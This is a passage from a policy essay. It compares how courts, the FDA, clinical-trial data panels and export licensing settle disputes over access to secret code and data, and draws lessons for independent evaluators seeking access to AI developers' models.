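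Cybergenetics again claimed trade secrecy but offered an inspection. A defence expert could view the code on an isolated computer under video surveillance and take handwritten notes, but would have to give the notes to the company afterwards. Any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. The prosecution later dropped the demand for the notes but kept the $1 million liability, even for negligence, and wanted the defence to buy $3 million of insurance. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

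The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, gave the kind of explanation that was missing in *Chubbs*. In a 24-page statement, he explained that he needed to run and test the code, document what he found and consult specialists in other fields. The appeals court set out four things for a judge to consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
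3. what safeguards could protect the company
4. any other relevant facts of the case

The appellate court found that Pickett had shown a particular need and ordered access to the code under a protective order. It left the details to the trial judge, but noted that a model order for patent cases in California lets experts print parts of the code and imposes no automatic fine.

Eighteen courts had already refused to let outsiders evaluate TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called those courts' reasoning a "house of cards", because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision without much scrutiny. That decision cited two validation studies, and Perlin was an author of both. By 2021, seven studies had been published, and he was an author of six. None had tested whether the code correctly implemented its intended method.

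The legal tests in the two cases are more alike than the results suggest, since both require the defendant to show a specific need. Much of the difference in results came from Adams's explanation and from discoveries made after *Chubbs*. New York City's laboratory had used its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, in thousands of prosecutions. When a court made the code available, reviewers found that the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculation without alerting the user, and the city stopped using it.

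The New Jersey judges also cited errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, but they acknowledged that testing had revealed those errors before anyone found them in the code. STRmix (2021) published a list of comments made about its software in the case that it considered incorrect. The New York program is therefore better evidence that reading code can reveal faults that validation studies miss.

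Running the code, as Adams requested, matters even more for AI, because a neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights and its code may be fairly short. If a court let an expert read an AI developer's code but not run the model, the expert would lack most of what they needed.

Within two weeks, prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider, as Cybergenetics reported in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021). That month, a federal judge handling another TrueAllele case found the *Pickett* analysis persuasive. Courts elsewhere still accepted the program. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Cases* (2025) lists 18 cases in which courts admitted its results between 2021 and April 2025, none of them from New Jersey.

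### A secret score with warnings

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a program called COMPAS, which estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge rated him high-risk on all three COMPAS scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years' confinement followed by five years' supervision.

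Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing without the COMPAS scores because he could not check how the software had produced them. Northpointe, its developer, treated the weighting of factors as a trade secret. The court's opinion mentions no offer of a confidential inspection. Loomis had only the scores, the answers to 21 questions about his history, and Northpointe's published general guide.

The court asked whether the score violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. It decided that it did not, because he could correct the answers and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. But judges could not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely live under supervision. Every report containing a score also had to warn the judge that:

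- the developer had kept the weighting of factors secret
- the scores identified high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk people
- some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had completed a study validating COMPAS for Wisconsin's population
- the program was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

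The court's answer on accuracy is weak. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he could not find out whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis contended it counted sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court never established which was true, because it held that either use would promote accuracy and so be acceptable.

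A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful, but not whether a particular score is too high or by how much. Apollo's right to describe what OpenAI withheld has the same weakness. In Loomis's case, disclosing the missing information might not have changed the result. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not then have challenged it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in 2017.

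### Whether the privilege should exist

California and New Jersey both give the owner of a trade secret a privilege to withhold it from a court, unless this would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that no such privilege should exist in criminal cases, because it is unsupported by history, harmful to defendants and unnecessary to protect the owner. The privilege also gives companies more protection than ordinary trade secret law, which does not forbid an authorised examiner from reading a secret in confidence.

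Supporters of the privilege reply that companies will invest less in software that makes trials more accurate if they have to reveal how it works. According to a review in Jotwell, Wexler answers that companies are already protected by the limits on discovery in criminal cases, judges' power to reject abusive requests, and protective orders. *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* (Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, 2022) adds an economic reason to doubt that disclosure would reduce investment. Crime laboratories want software whose results courts will accept, and each favourable ruling makes the next more likely. A rival that obtained TrueAllele's code would still lack TrueAllele's record of favourable rulings.

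Cybergenetics has a better reply when it argues that experts don't need the source code, because they can test whether the program gives reliable results by running it but not by reading the code. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the company had let defence experts test the program in earlier cases. Cybergenetics also says it has assisted the defence in 355 cases. Its list of exonerations includes people who had spent decades in prison, so driving the company out of this work could hurt innocent defendants too.

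This is a good reason to start with testing but not to stop there. The New York program had passed validation studies. In *Pickett*, the technology-policy group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on the evidence was newer than every study the prosecution had cited. Experts can also test only the cases they think of, and reading the code may show them which unusual cases to try.

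The argument about necessity doesn't require a privilege either. If running the program would answer the defendant's question, the judge can refuse to order disclosure of the code on that ground. The privilege makes a difference when the code is relevant but the defendant cannot prove in advance that it is essential, which is the position of someone who has never seen it. Wexler is therefore right about criminal cases. A researcher who faces no criminal charge has a weaker claim, and *Pickett*'s requirement of a specific need seems a fair standard for researchers.

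Civil courts already order companies to show source code to a competitor's lawyers and experts. In *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*, Michaels compares the trade secret privilege in criminal cases with patent litigation, and the comparison makes it harder to argue that a murder defendant should see less. Siems and colleagues note that Idaho passed a law in 2019 to stop companies from citing trade secrecy to block discovery about pretrial risk-assessment algorithms. Bills introduced in Congress in 2019 and 2021 would have ended the privilege in federal criminal cases. But many courts still allow it, as a California appeals court in effect did when it reversed an order to produce STRmix's code (Justia, *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*, 2018).

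### The neutrals a judge can use

A protective order still lets the other side's expert see the secret. A judge who wants a neutral examination can appoint a special master, an outsider who handles a technical or laborious part of the case, or an expert who reports to the court. The judge can also read the material in private, which lawyers call *in camera* review. These are the main federal rules:

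| | Special master (Civil Procedure Rule 53) | Court's expert (Evidence Rule 706) | Private review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the neutral? | The judge, after hearing the parties, who can suggest candidates | The judge, who can ask the parties for nominations | The judge usually does the work |
| Who pays? | Usually the parties, in shares set by the judge | Public funds in criminal cases; the parties in most civil cases | No separate fee |
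| What can the neutral see? | Whatever falls within the appointment order | Whatever the judge makes available | What the owner submits |
| Do the findings bind? | The judge can adopt, change or reject them | No, they are evidence | They lead to a binding ruling |
| How can a party object? | Normally within 21 days | By questioning the expert and calling its own | By appeal, often without seeing the material |

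Rule 53 applies to federal civil cases, and state courts have their own versions. When dividing a master's fee, the judge considers how much is at stake, what each party can afford and whether one side is more to blame for the appointment. That last factor gives a developer a reason to avoid unnecessary disputes. The judge normally reviews a master's disputed findings of fact and law afresh, so a master's mistake need not decide the case.

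Judges cannot refer a whole case to a special master just because the subject is technical. In 1998, a federal appeals court stopped a judge from referring the main questions in a Microsoft antitrust dispute to the law professor Lawrence Lessig, because Microsoft had not consented. Special masters more often supervise discovery, and the judge in the copyright cases against OpenAI could have appointed one to do that.

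In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a copyright case from the early 1990s, the judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to help compare the two companies' programs. Rule 706 gave both companies the right to question Davis. The judge drew on Davis's help but made the decision himself, finding that Altai's rewritten program did not infringe. An appeals court rejected the complaint that he had relied too heavily on Davis.

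In *State v. Chun*, a case about Draeger's Alcotest breathalyser, New Jersey's Supreme Court appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired appeals judge, as special master. It later ordered an independent review of Draeger's code. The review found significant errors, according to the Appellate Division in *Pickett*. In 2008, the Supreme Court allowed the Alcotest to remain in use with corrections and limits. The case took more than two years, much of it spent on the science of breath testing. The code review took part of 2007.

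Neutral experts can also be expensive. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over Android software, Google reported paying nearly $1 million towards the fees of James Kearl, an economist the judge appointed to assess damages. Kearl was not examining code, and a narrower question would cost less. But a small research group would struggle to split even a tenth of that amount equally with an AI developer.

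Private review is the cheapest option but the least suitable for complicated software. The New Jersey judges noted that deciding whether to disclose code requires a working knowledge of software, which many judges lack. Private review suits short documents, such as an email that a company wants to redact. A judge may also be tempted to use it when any disclosure could destroy the secret's value. Garcha (2018) describes government hacking tools that identify suspects through software vulnerabilities and can become useless once someone reveals their code. Separate procedures apply when such evidence is classified.

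California law also lets the judge vet an expert to examine the secret instead of examining it personally. Under the rules quoted in *Chubbs*, the judge can review an expert's employment history and interview the expert in private. The judge must reject anyone whose economic interests compete with the owner's, unless no other expert is available, and must record the reasons for any rejection under seal. Screening AI evaluators this way would be fairer than leaving approval to the developer, as Transluce's agreement does.

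### When only the neutral sees the evidence

A court-appointed expert can answer the judge's question but may not know which other questions would help the defendant. Adams, who had already studied similar programs, looked for ways a DNA program might have overstated the case against a particular person. A court-appointed expert might check that the program follows its written design and never ask whether that design produces unfair results for one kind of sample. The Appellate Division thought an expert working for someone in the defendant's position should do the evaluation.

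The abstract of Wexler's later article, *Law Enforcement Privilege*, begins "You can't question a secret you haven't been told." A claimant who has not seen the material can't tell whether the neutral missed a file or misread a result, and has little to argue on appeal. A single neutral's mistake may go unnoticed for years, whereas opposing experts have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. *Chun* and *Altai* worked fairly well partly because the parties could challenge the technical findings.

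To reduce this loss, the claimant can submit questions before the review, and the neutral can publish the method used and list the questions the material did not answer. Letting one vetted expert for the claimant see the same files would be better still. If the risk of a leak is too dangerous even then, a review by the neutral alone is better than accepting the developer's word, but the neutral should state plainly in the report that nobody on the claimant's side checked it.

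### Neutrals without a lawsuit

A developer and an evaluator could copy much of this in a contract. They could name a retired judge and a technical expert before any disagreement arose, agree how to divide the fee, and allow both sides to question a draft decision. For some disputes, this would be faster than litigation because the neutral would have only one question to decide. For example, OpenAI and Apollo could ask whether access to one part of one model's training is enough to assess the claims in their agreement. The neutral would need the agreement and a list of the available records, but might not have to read the records.

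The contract could not give the neutral a judge's powers. Nobody could compel a developer to sign it, and someone who leaked material would face a claim for damages instead of punishment for contempt of court. The neutral would also depend on the developer for a complete list of records. A right to question the engineers who maintain those records would help, as sworn testimony helped the newspapers suing OpenAI.

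Splitting the neutral's fee equally would discourage evaluators from using the procedure, but a neutral who relied on one developer for regular work would face the same pressure that METR described. The developer could pay most of the fee into a fund that someone else manages, and the evaluator could contribute a small amount to discourage trivial complaints.

The criminal cases also suggest a penalty that does not require a court. The trial judge in *Chubbs* let the prosecution withhold the code but barred it from using the results if it did. The New Jersey court likewise made the duty to disclose depend on the state's choice to rely on TrueAllele. A contract could bar a developer that rejects the neutral's decision from citing the assessment as evidence that its model is safe. The developer could still keep its secret but would lose much of the benefit of having invited an evaluator.

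## Medicines regulators and independent panels for trial data

A drug maker can refuse to show its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it then cannot sell the drug in the United States. The agency therefore sees far more than AI evaluators usually do, and many of the access disputes come from outsiders who want to read what the company submitted. Some companies now let independent panels decide whether researchers may study their clinical trial data. These panels are the closest existing precedent for an arbiter of disputes over access to AI models.

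### What the company must show

Federal law forbids the sale of a new drug until the FDA approves an application for it. The application must include full reports of the studies on the drug's safety and effectiveness, a list of its ingredients, and a description of how the company makes it. Reviewers receive results for individual patients as well as averages, so the agency's statisticians can redo the company's analysis. Inspectors can visit the factories and the clinics that ran the trials.

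The company also carries the burden of proof. If reviewers find a gap in the evidence, they can decline to approve the drug and list what is missing, so a company that withholds a file risks the whole product. According to early figures in the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, the agency approved, in the first round of review, 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard applications filed the previous year.

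A drug company must disclose a product's formula to FDA reviewers even if the formula is a trade secret. In return, an FDA employee who leaks the formula commits a federal crime. The company does not approve each reviewer, whereas OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's staff.

Companies also help pay for the review. Since 1992 they have paid fees to the FDA, which in exchange has promised to meet deadlines, such as acting on 90% of standard applications for new types of drug within ten months of filing. The fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Critics have long worried that an agency funded this way will be too eager to please the industry. But paying the fee does not let a company choose its reviewers or end their contract, so the pressure is weaker than what METR described.

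This power depends on the drug company needing approval. No US law requires an AI developer to obtain comparable approval before releasing a model, so a developer can refuse an evaluator access and still sell the model.

### A secret the customer never sees

Drug companies often buy ingredients from suppliers that do not want to reveal how they make them. The FDA still has to check the ingredients, so it lets the supplier send the details directly to the agency in a confidential drug master file. The supplier then signs a letter authorising a particular customer to rely on the file. The customer includes the letter in its application, and the FDA's reviewers read the file without showing it to the customer.

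According to FDA's draft guidance *Cross-Center Master Files* (2025), submitting a master file is voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor rejects the file itself. Reviewers normally open the file only when an application refers to it. They also need a letter from the supplier, even if the supplier and the customer are the same company.

A letter of authorization has to be precise. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026) gives the invented example of a supplier with two factories, one of which the FDA has never inspected. A customer buys only from the inspected factory, but reviewers assume that it uses both and decline to approve its drug. The supplier solves the problem with a new letter that names the inspected factory.

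A similar arrangement could help a company that builds a medical product on another developer's AI model. The developer could show a regulator how it trained the model without revealing the details to the company. But the FDA limits this kind of reliance. The maker of a biological product, such as a vaccine, generally cannot use a master file for information about the active substance itself. The manufacturing process largely determines what a biological product is, so the agency wants the seller to understand and control that process. AI models depend just as heavily on their training, and a seller that knows nothing about that training may be unable to vouch for the product, even if a regulator has read the file.

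### Appeals inside the agency

A company can contest an FDA scientific decision without going to court, for example when reviewers halt a trial or decline to approve a drug. FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017) sets out the procedure:

1. The company asks the officials who made the decision to reconsider it.
2. If they refuse, the company sends a written appeal to the next manager up and states the outcome it wants.
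3. The manager should respond within 30 days. A request for clarification, a meeting or expert advice counts as a response and starts a new 30-day period once the manager has what was requested.
4. If the manager denies the appeal, the company can go up another level. After the last one, it can ask the commissioner, who runs the FDA and can decline to take the case.

The appeal must rest on the same information the first officials had. A company with new data, or a new analysis of old data, must take it back to those officials. This stops companies from saving their best evidence for a more sympathetic manager. A company can also ask for an advisory committee of outside experts, but the committee's advice does not bind the agency.

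*Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) reports that the FDA's main drug centre accepted 81% of appeals for review between 2003 and 2014 and denied 84% of those it accepted. Appeals that stopped at one level took a median of 30 days, while those that went to a second level took a median of 211. Companies took 29 appeals to a higher level, and the centre completely reversed the earlier decision in only one of them.

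The success rate alone does not show whether the reviewers were usually right or their managers were reluctant to overrule them. Golden also quotes industry lawyers who say that a formal denial can hide a partial win, such as an easier route to approval than the reviewers first offered.

The procedure has become less common. The agency issued 35 responses to such disputes in the 2020 fiscal year and 7 in 2025, though some of these may concern the same appeal. It met the 30-day target for 15 of the 16 responses in 2024. An interim response meets the target, so companies heard back quickly, but their disputes may have lasted much longer.

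Everyone who decides these appeals works for the FDA. Transluce's agreement has a similar procedure, which sends a complaint up through OpenAI to a committee of its parent foundation, but the FDA's version at least has deadlines and written reasons. The FDA can also convene a more independent Public Board of Inquiry, made up of outside scientists, but Golden found that it had done so only twice, for the sweetener aspartame and the contraceptive Depo-Provera. In 1980, the aspartame board advised against approval until the manufacturer had done more tests for brain tumours, but the commissioner approved the sweetener the following year.

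Patients, doctors and researchers generally cannot appeal. The FDA explains that an outsider is very unlikely to have the information needed to support an appeal. That is largely because the agency keeps much of this information confidential.

### How an outsider asks for the file

Anyone can request FDA records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), without giving a reason. Exemption 4 of the act lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is confidential. If a company's documents might fall under that exemption, the request proceeds as follows:

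1. The requester describes the records. The FDA has 20 working days to respond, though large requests often take much longer.
2. Staff find the records and decide which parts to release. If they are considering the release of information that may be confidential, they notify the company.
3. The company has five working days to object and must give all its reasons.
4. If the FDA rejects the objection, it explains why and sends the company a copy of what it plans to release. The company has five more working days to sue.
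5. If the company does sue, FDA rules keep the records closed until the case and all the appeals are over.
6. If the agency withholds records, the requester can appeal to the department that oversees it and then sue.

Courts review the agency's decision more strictly when a requester sues than when a company sues to stop a release. In a requester's suit, the judge considers the question afresh and the agency has to justify each deletion, if necessary by showing the judge the documents in private. In a company's suit, the judge normally asks only whether the agency acted reasonably on the information it had. Delay favours the company, however, because suing keeps the file closed.

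Five days is a sensible limit for a company to object, since it knows its own documents. An AI developer could also meet that limit, at least for a short report. But an automatic hold through every appeal could easily outlast the model in dispute.

### What counts as confidential

In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a consumer group asked for records of clinical studies on lenses implanted in the eye. The federal appeals court in Washington had to decide whether safety and effectiveness data were trade secrets. It held that under FOIA a trade secret must be a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that someone uses to make a product, and must result from innovation or substantial effort. This definition is much narrower than the one in federal trade secrets law, which covers business information of any kind.

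The court's definition of a trade secret could cover the recipe for a lens but not a record of how many patients the lens injured. The same distinction would be useful in AI disputes, where model weights and training code would probably qualify as trade secrets but the results of a safety test would not. Those results could still be exempt as confidential commercial information, a category the Supreme Court later made easier to satisfy.

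*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received from food stamps. For decades, many courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before they treated such information as confidential. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

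A company that keeps everything secret can satisfy much of this test by showing that it does, even if a competitor would learn nothing useful from disclosure. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, would have required the owner to show some genuine harm.

Part of that requirement now applies through a different FOIA provision. Since 2016, agencies may withhold information only if they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids its release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a journalist sought trial data on eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. A federal appeals court in New York held that Exemption 4 protects the company's commercial or financial interest. The court ruled for the FDA because the agency had shown that releasing the data would foreseeably harm the drug's maker. Showing that the company usually kept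 such data secret would not have been enough. A requirement of specific harm is the better rule for an access dispute, because a decider can at least test whether the harm is likely.

### Fifty-five thousand pages a month

Even an undisputed right to see records may be worth little if the release takes decades. In August 2021, the nonprofit Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked the FDA for the data behind its approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. FDA rules make a licensed vaccine's safety and effectiveness data immediately available to the public except in extraordinary circumstances. The two sides could not agree on how fast the agency should release the documents, so each proposed a schedule to the court (*Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas).

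The FDA offered to release 500 pages a month. *Federal Judge Tells FDA it Must Make Public 55,000 Pages a Month* gives the total as 450,000 pages, which would have taken 75 years at that rate. On January 6, 2022, Judge Mark Pittman ordered the agency to release 12,000 pages by the end of the month and then 55,000 every 30 days. That schedule would take about eight months, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA must hit the gas on FOIA request tied to Pfizer's COVID-19*.

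The agency had said that it needed about eight minutes to check each page for confidential material. At that rate, 500 pages would take 67 hours, less than half of one employee's working month, which was very little effort for records of such public interest. But 55,000 pages would take more than 7,300 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 46 people. FDA (2022) told the court that complying would cost at least $4 million to $5 million and take resources from its other disclosure work, and that it could not guarantee success.

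The page count was also wrong. Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency (2023) told the court that both sides had repeatedly used figures between 300,000 and 400,000, and that the FDA had only just disclosed that the total was about 1.2 million. The group accused the agency of having long known the real number. At the rate the FDA first offered, releasing 1.2 million pages would have taken 200 years. Like the judge in the ChatGPT logs case, Pittman had to weigh the burden of disclosure without a reliable account of what the disclosing party held.

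In 2023, the same group won faster release of more vaccine records, which the FDA had proposed to release over at least 23.5 years (Department of Justice, *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA*, 2023). Together the two orders covered about 5.7 million pages. To comply, the FDA had to release between 90,000 and 180,000 pages a month from July 2023.

Part of the burden fell on other requesters. According to the Department of Justice's *Informed Consent Action Network v. FDA* (2024), another judge partly granted the agency's request to pause a later requester's lawsuit, citing the workload from the two orders. In July 2025, a third judge accepted that the orders and staff cuts had overstretched the FDA's records office, according to the department's *Wright v. HHS* (2025).

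Pittman was right to reject a 75-year schedule, but a monthly page quota gives a table of side effects no priority over a blank form. Before setting a pace, an adjudicator should have someone count the records and ask the claimant which ones matter most.

### A university decides for Johnson & Johnson

FOIA covers only records that the government holds, and everyone who requests a record gets the same redacted copy. Researchers who want to reanalyse a trial usually need each patient's results, with names removed, in a format that statistical software can use. Companies hold those files, and since 2013 many have agreed to share them through a third party.

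The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project, led by two Yale medical professors, is the most independent of the third parties. Johnson & Johnson turned to it after calls for drug companies to be more open, according to Future of Privacy Forum (2023). Janssen, the company's pharmaceutical business, described the agreement as the first in which a company let a completely independent body make the final decision on every request. Johnson & Johnson has funded the work through research grants to Yale. The project's current partners are Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, its former consumer business.

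Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026) explains that project staff ask whether a request's scientific purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge, whether the data could answer the question, and whether summary results would be enough. The last question is the same test of necessity that suits a privacy objection. If the staff cannot judge the science, they consult experts with no ties to the project or the company, and an independent steering committee helps make the final decision. YODA rejects requests made for litigation or commercial purposes.

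Johnson & Johnson has no veto over who studies the 500 or so trials already on YODA's platform. It only checks whether someone is already doing similar research, and finding some does not block the request. If a trial is not yet on the platform, the company assesses whether it can legally share the data and how much work that would take, which gives it a good deal of control over which trials are added.

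Approved researchers work on a secure platform that supplies statistical software and does not let them copy or download the data. YODA considers sending data outside the platform only when the work cannot be done on it. An agreement lasts a year and can be renewed. For five years after the project, researchers can return to the platform to check their published results, but a new analysis needs a new application.

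YODA publishes each proposal, a summary of the company's assessment, any outside reviews and its own decision. Researchers can therefore read earlier decisions before applying, and critics can see whether the project treats unfriendly proposals more harshly. Private AI agreements lack this public record.

The YODA Project aims to decide within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement. It can take far longer if a trial's data are not ready. For *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, researchers asked YODA for three studies in May 2020, when the data were unavailable. YODA told them in March 2021 that they could apply, and they received the data that October. Projects that used YODA had produced 215 publications by January 2026.

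### Panels that share the decision with companies

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com began in 2013 as a website for the drug company GSK, and 13 other companies joined within two years. The participating companies and research funders pay for it. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, announced in *New independent review panel for clinical data sharing website appointed* that it had chosen a new panel to make the review of data requests more independent of the companies.

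The panel sees a proposal only after the company has cleared it. According to *Review of Requests*, Wellcome first checks that the form is complete, that the team includes a statistician and that the researchers intend to publish. The company then checks whether the patients' consent covers the study and whether the data can support it. It can also decline a proposal that competes with the company's own publication plans. Some companies can, in exceptional cases, decline one that poses a competitive risk. The panel then considers the scientific case, the team's qualifications and any conflicts of interest. It gives reasons for a refusal and may invite the researcher to resubmit, but the researcher cannot appeal.

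Vivli, a nonprofit platform funded by grants and by fees from the organisations that supply data, leaves even more to the company. Data suppliers can choose to review requests themselves or send them to Vivli's independent panel. Wellcome helped to run the panel when Vivli (2020) published the panel's charter, and an independent consultant is now its secretary, according to Vivli's *News & Events*. In the European reanalysis, Pfizer refused a request made through Vivli because it found insufficient scientific merit in the researchers' approach. Even an honest company's judgement of a project's merit deserves some suspicion when the project checks the company's own trial.

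| | YODA | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the science? | Yale's project, with outside experts if needed | A panel appointed by Wellcome | An independent panel or the data supplier, as the supplier chooses |
| Who pays? | Johnson & Johnson, through grants to Yale | Participating companies and funders | Data suppliers and grant-makers |
| Can the company block a request? | Only by not making a trial available | Yes, before the panel sees it | Yes, if it reviews requests itself |
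| How do researchers view the data? | Secure platform, with rare exceptions | Secure online system | Secure online platform |

### What happened to the requests

*Metrics* (2024) traces what happened to the 757 proposals that ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had received by April 2024. The panel approved 484 and turned down or sent back 91, an approval rate of 84%. Another 24 failed the earlier checks, and only two failed because of a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. On these numbers, the companies rarely used their most worrying power, which was to block proposals on those two grounds.

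The panel ruled only on trials that the companies had already agreed to list. When researchers asked about unlisted trials, the company alone decided. By September 2022, companies had agreed to share 726 of these trials and refused 1,034, or 59%. The rate varied widely between companies. GSK agreed to share 216 of the 303 unlisted trials requested, and Eisai agreed to 6 of 67. Some refusals were surely unavoidable, because old data can be impossible to anonymise or may belong to someone else. Still, the panel's approval rate alone would give a badly inflated picture of how much the companies were willing to share.

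Researchers also withdrew or stopped responding in 218 cases before they received any data, which is more than the number of proposals refused. Some probably lost their funding or found another source, but delay must have discouraged others. The site listed an expected decision time of about 90 days. The median time from submission to access was five months for the four proposals from 2021 with a recorded time. By April 2024, data had been ready for 374 proposals, and 129 had led to a publication.

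Vivli is now the busier platform, partly because GSK has sent all its new requests there since 2023 (GSK, 2025). Vivli had received 2,233 requests by October 1, and lists 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn, though these categories overlap (Vivli, 2026). Approvals outnumber denials by nearly four to one, but researchers withdrew more than a third of all requests. The approved work has led to 646 publications.

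Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* (2026) lists the company, the proposal and the reason for each refusal. Pfizer, for example, refused data for a study of which patients benefit from treatment for Crohn's disease, on the ground that the request fell outside its own data-sharing policy. A company that writes the policy decides such requests before anyone makes them. Publishing the refusals at least lets outsiders count them and ask why one company refuses more than another.

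### Finished records and changing models

The panels show that companies will let a neutral body decide who sees valuable files, and will keep taking part even when it approves most requests. Whether this would work for AI depends mainly on what the researcher wants to see.

A completed trial doesn't change, so data received in 2026 are as useful for checking a 2020 result as they were in 2020. A five-month wait for them is therefore irritating but tolerable. The same wait would be longer than Transluce's or Apollo's entire assessment at OpenAI.

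A saved version of a model is closer to a trial dataset. If the developer keeps the version it tested, researchers can repeat the test later, much as YODA's users can check their published results. Records of a past incident and the results of a company's internal safety tests also no longer change. A panel could assess written proposals to study these materials and provide a secure system for doing so, much as YODA does.

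Chat logs, like trial data, are finished records, but they are harder to share safely. Trial data are mostly tables, which are fairly easy to strip of names, whereas conversations can identify people in many ways. YODA decided not to accept requests for specialised material such as medical images because preparing it was too difficult, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). Trial participants have also signed consent forms, which reviewers can compare with the proposed study, while chatbot users have usually agreed only to a company's general terms.

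The panels work best when researchers know in advance which analyses they want to run. A statistician can describe an analysis of blood pressure in 2,000 patients before seeing the data. But METR's investigators at OpenAI kept changing their questions as they read, so having to reapply for each new analysis would have stopped them almost at once. A panel for such work would have to approve a subject and a set of records, and let the investigators choose their own methods.

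A more serious difference is that copying would harm an AI developer more than a drug company. If a rival obtained a drug company's trial data, patents and FDA rules would still limit what it could do with them. For example, after the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, makers of generic drugs generally have to wait at least five years to win approval based on the original company's trials. The original company can therefore show its data to outsiders and keep much of the data's commercial value. The law offers much less help once someone has copied model weights, so weights need the secure platform that is only a useful precaution for trial data.

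Trial data are also hard to use as a weapon. The criteria listed by YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com cover the merit of the research, the competence of the team and conflicts of interest, but not whether the applicant might use the material to attack someone. A decision on a request for a model with its safeguards removed would depend on that question, and medical researchers have no particular skill in answering it.

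## Export licensing and disputes over security secrets

Export licensing officials regularly judge whether a recipient might misuse something dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its staff consider who will receive an item, what they will use it for and how reliable they are. Other agencies can object, and a procedure with short deadlines settles disagreements.

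The agency that wants to keep information classified is often the only one that knows how much harm its release would do. The US has a panel that can overrule agencies' classification decisions and a statute that lets judges replace secret evidence in criminal cases with summaries.

### How agencies settle a licence

In its regulation *Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out how it handles licence applications. BIS has nine days to approve an application, say it intends to refuse it, ask for more information or refer the case to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis for them. If an agency sends no recommendation in time, or objects without giving reasons, BIS treats it as having no objection.

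If the agencies disagree, the case goes up through the levels set out in President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995).

| Level | Who decides | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Its chair, appointed by the commerce secretary, after considering the agencies' views | 14 days after recommendations are due |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the departments, by majority vote | 11 days after an appeal |
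| Export Administration Review Board | The heads of the departments, by majority vote | 11 days after an appeal |
| President | The President | No deadline |

An agency has five days to appeal each decision, and a decision that nobody appeals is final. If every agency uses all its time, the case reaches the President on day 90, the limit for the whole procedure.

The order also gives a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the State Department absorbed that agency in 1999, leaving Commerce, State, Defense and Energy as the voting members. A later order, which IPMall reproduces, adds the Justice Department for certain encryption products. The representatives of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who know most about a threat, can attend and describe it but cannot vote.

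A more senior official must bring each successive appeal. Only a presidential appointee can take a case to the advisory committee, and only the head of a department can take it to the review board. A licensing officer who loses must therefore persuade a senior official that the case is worth their time. This discourages trivial appeals without charging a fee that a small organisation could not afford.

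In *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes a proposal in Congress that would have let any one agency's view dominate the process. The most cautious agency would then have won almost every dispute. Under the existing rules, that agency has to convince the Operating Committee's chair or a majority of the other departments.

### What the applicant can do

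The applicant has far fewer rights than the agencies. It can give information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but only an agency can appeal the chair's decision to the next level.

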